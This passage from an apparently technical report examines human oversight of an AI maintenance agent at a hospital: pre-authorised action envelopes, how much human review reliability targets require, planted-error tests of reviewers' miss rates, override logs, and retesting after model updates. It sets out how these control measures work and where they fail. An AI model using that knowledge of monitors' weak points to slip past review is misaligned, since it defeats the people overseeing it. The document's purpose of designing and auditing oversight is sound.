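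None of these functions requires a person to approve each action. The paper proposes an action envelope, a set of reversible actions that a named person authorises in advance. The agent can take these actions without further approval, and people audit a sample afterwards. At the hospital, the head of networks could authorise printer updates and restarts of spare servers, and be held responsible if that choice proved wrong.

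A critic can reply that this makes the head of networks accountable for a policy but leaves nobody accountable for the decision that harmed a particular patient. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective overseers have the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role, and that the first three are together sufficient for moral responsibility. The head of networks meets those three for the envelope but not for a restart at 3 a.m. that nobody saw.

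An engineer who approves that restart without access to the operating schedule does not meet the four conditions either, because the engineer lacks the necessary knowledge. Adding a signature would give the hospital somebody to blame without making that person fairly responsible. The same improvements often serve both accountability and error reduction, but the goals are different, because an engineer could satisfy all four conditions and still miss one dangerous command in six.

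A person harmed by a decision may also want a human to hear their explanation and reconsider the case. This is a strong reason for human involvement in decisions about bail or benefits, but a weaker one in server maintenance, where the person harmed is more likely to want an apology and a repair. A safety case should list this reason, like accountability, separately from the failure calculation.

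### How much review a target requires

A hospital that does not need a person on every decision can ask how many decisions a person has to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this with 16 AI systems that audited medical records. Each system answered 750 questions, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to a person. If *c* is the share accepted automatically, *s* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

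reliability = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

The researchers set a reliability target of 76 percent. On half the cases, they chose the threshold that needed the least review while reaching 81 percent, five points above the target. They then froze the threshold and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound reached 76 percent. They assumed that 90 percent of reviewed cases would end up right, and did not measure the human reviewers.

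| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to a person | Lower bound on reliability | Human success needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either and had an estimated reliability of 76.2 percent, but the lower bound on its reliability was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five different values, and no threshold that left some cases unreviewed reached the required 81 percent on the first half of the cases.

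The last column gives the minimum reviewer performance that the safety case needs. The published figures imply that roughly 54 percent of the cases sent on from Sonnet 5 were wrong, compared with 36 percent from GPT-5.4. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment missed 42 percent of wrong answers and changed about 16 percent of right answers to wrong ones. If the reviewers performed the same way, about 70 percent of Sonnet 5's reviewed cases would end up right, which is just enough to qualify, while GPT-5.4 would reach about 75 percent and still fall short.

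Chatrath and colleagues warn against ranking systems at a single target, because a system with few confidence levels may have to overshoot it. In one pair of equally accurate systems, the one with the better confidence signal needed more review (61.9 percent compared with 33.9 percent). Their method also cannot confirm the hospital's target, since 375 test cases provide little evidence about failures that should occur once in 31,200 actions. But the hospital can draw on the method to ask any vendor what share of the agent's proposals a person must check and how good that person has to be.

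### Planted errors, override logs and updates

After approval, the hospital has to keep checking that the claim is still true. Planted errors are the most direct test of *m*. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 10 percent would catch 29 planted errors in a row only 4.7 percent of the time (0.9²⁹). A perfect score on 29 therefore supports a claim that *m* is below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. The table assumes that the hospital plants 50 errors every nine months, as in the trial, so that dangerous commands stay rare.

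| Claim about *m* | Planted errors needed with no miss | Planted errors needed with one miss | Time needed with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 22 | 2.5 months |
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 5 months |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 4.5 years |

These times apply to a team tested as a group, and testing each of four engineers separately would take four times as long. Good reviewers will often fail the test, since an engineer who misses only 5 percent of errors has a 23 percent chance of catching all 29. Most organisations cannot practically show that *m* is below 0.01, so a safety case that needs such a low figure should rely on an engineered safeguard.

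Planted errors can also reveal a decline in how well reviewers catch mistakes. The hospital plants about 17 each quarter and, at a miss rate of 16 percent, should expect about three misses. If it investigates whenever there are six or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 4 percent of quarters. If the miss rate rises to 40 percent, it has about a 74 percent chance of noticing within a single quarter. Reviewers can score well on catches just by being more suspicious, so managers should read these results together with the override log.

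The override log provides the evidence for *w*. It should record the reason for every rejection, whether a later check found the rejected command safe, and what happened to the wards. The log also gives an indirect check on misses. With 300 proposals a week and an error rate of 1 percent, engineers who catch 84 percent of errors should make two or three correct rejections a week. If that number falls to zero for a month, either the agent has improved or the engineers have stopped looking. The planted errors will show which explanation is right.

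*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds two warning signs: the median review time compared with the time available for the decision, and the length of the queue. If engineers start approving restarts in four seconds, the hospital can notice the problem before the next quarter's results. The paper also recommends regular practice without the AI, followed by a test of how many planted faults people catch unaided, so that managers notice fading skills before an emergency.

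ONR considers it good practice to keep a schedule of every human action that a safety case relies on, listing the equipment and training each action needs and where the evidence for it is kept. If the hospital redesigned the review screen, its schedule would show that the 16 percent miss rate came from the old screen.

The response to a model update should depend on what has changed. Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from existing records when only the target or the assumption about reviewers changes, but rerun the tests when the agent, its tools or its tasks change. Lee and colleagues suggest making a separate claim for each update that the system remains acceptably safe, and supporting it with a comparison with the previous version and limits set in advance. Neither procedure includes retesting the human reviewer, which the hospital should also do because a new model may make different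 mistakes or explain them more persuasively.

An improvement in the agent can invalidate the claim as easily as a fault can. At the measured rates, the reviewer prevents more failures than they cause only while the agent is wrong more than about once in 840 proposals. If an update brings the agent's error rate below that, the hospital should narrow the reviewer's override or move routine commands into the pre-authorised envelope, even though the engineers are working as well as before.
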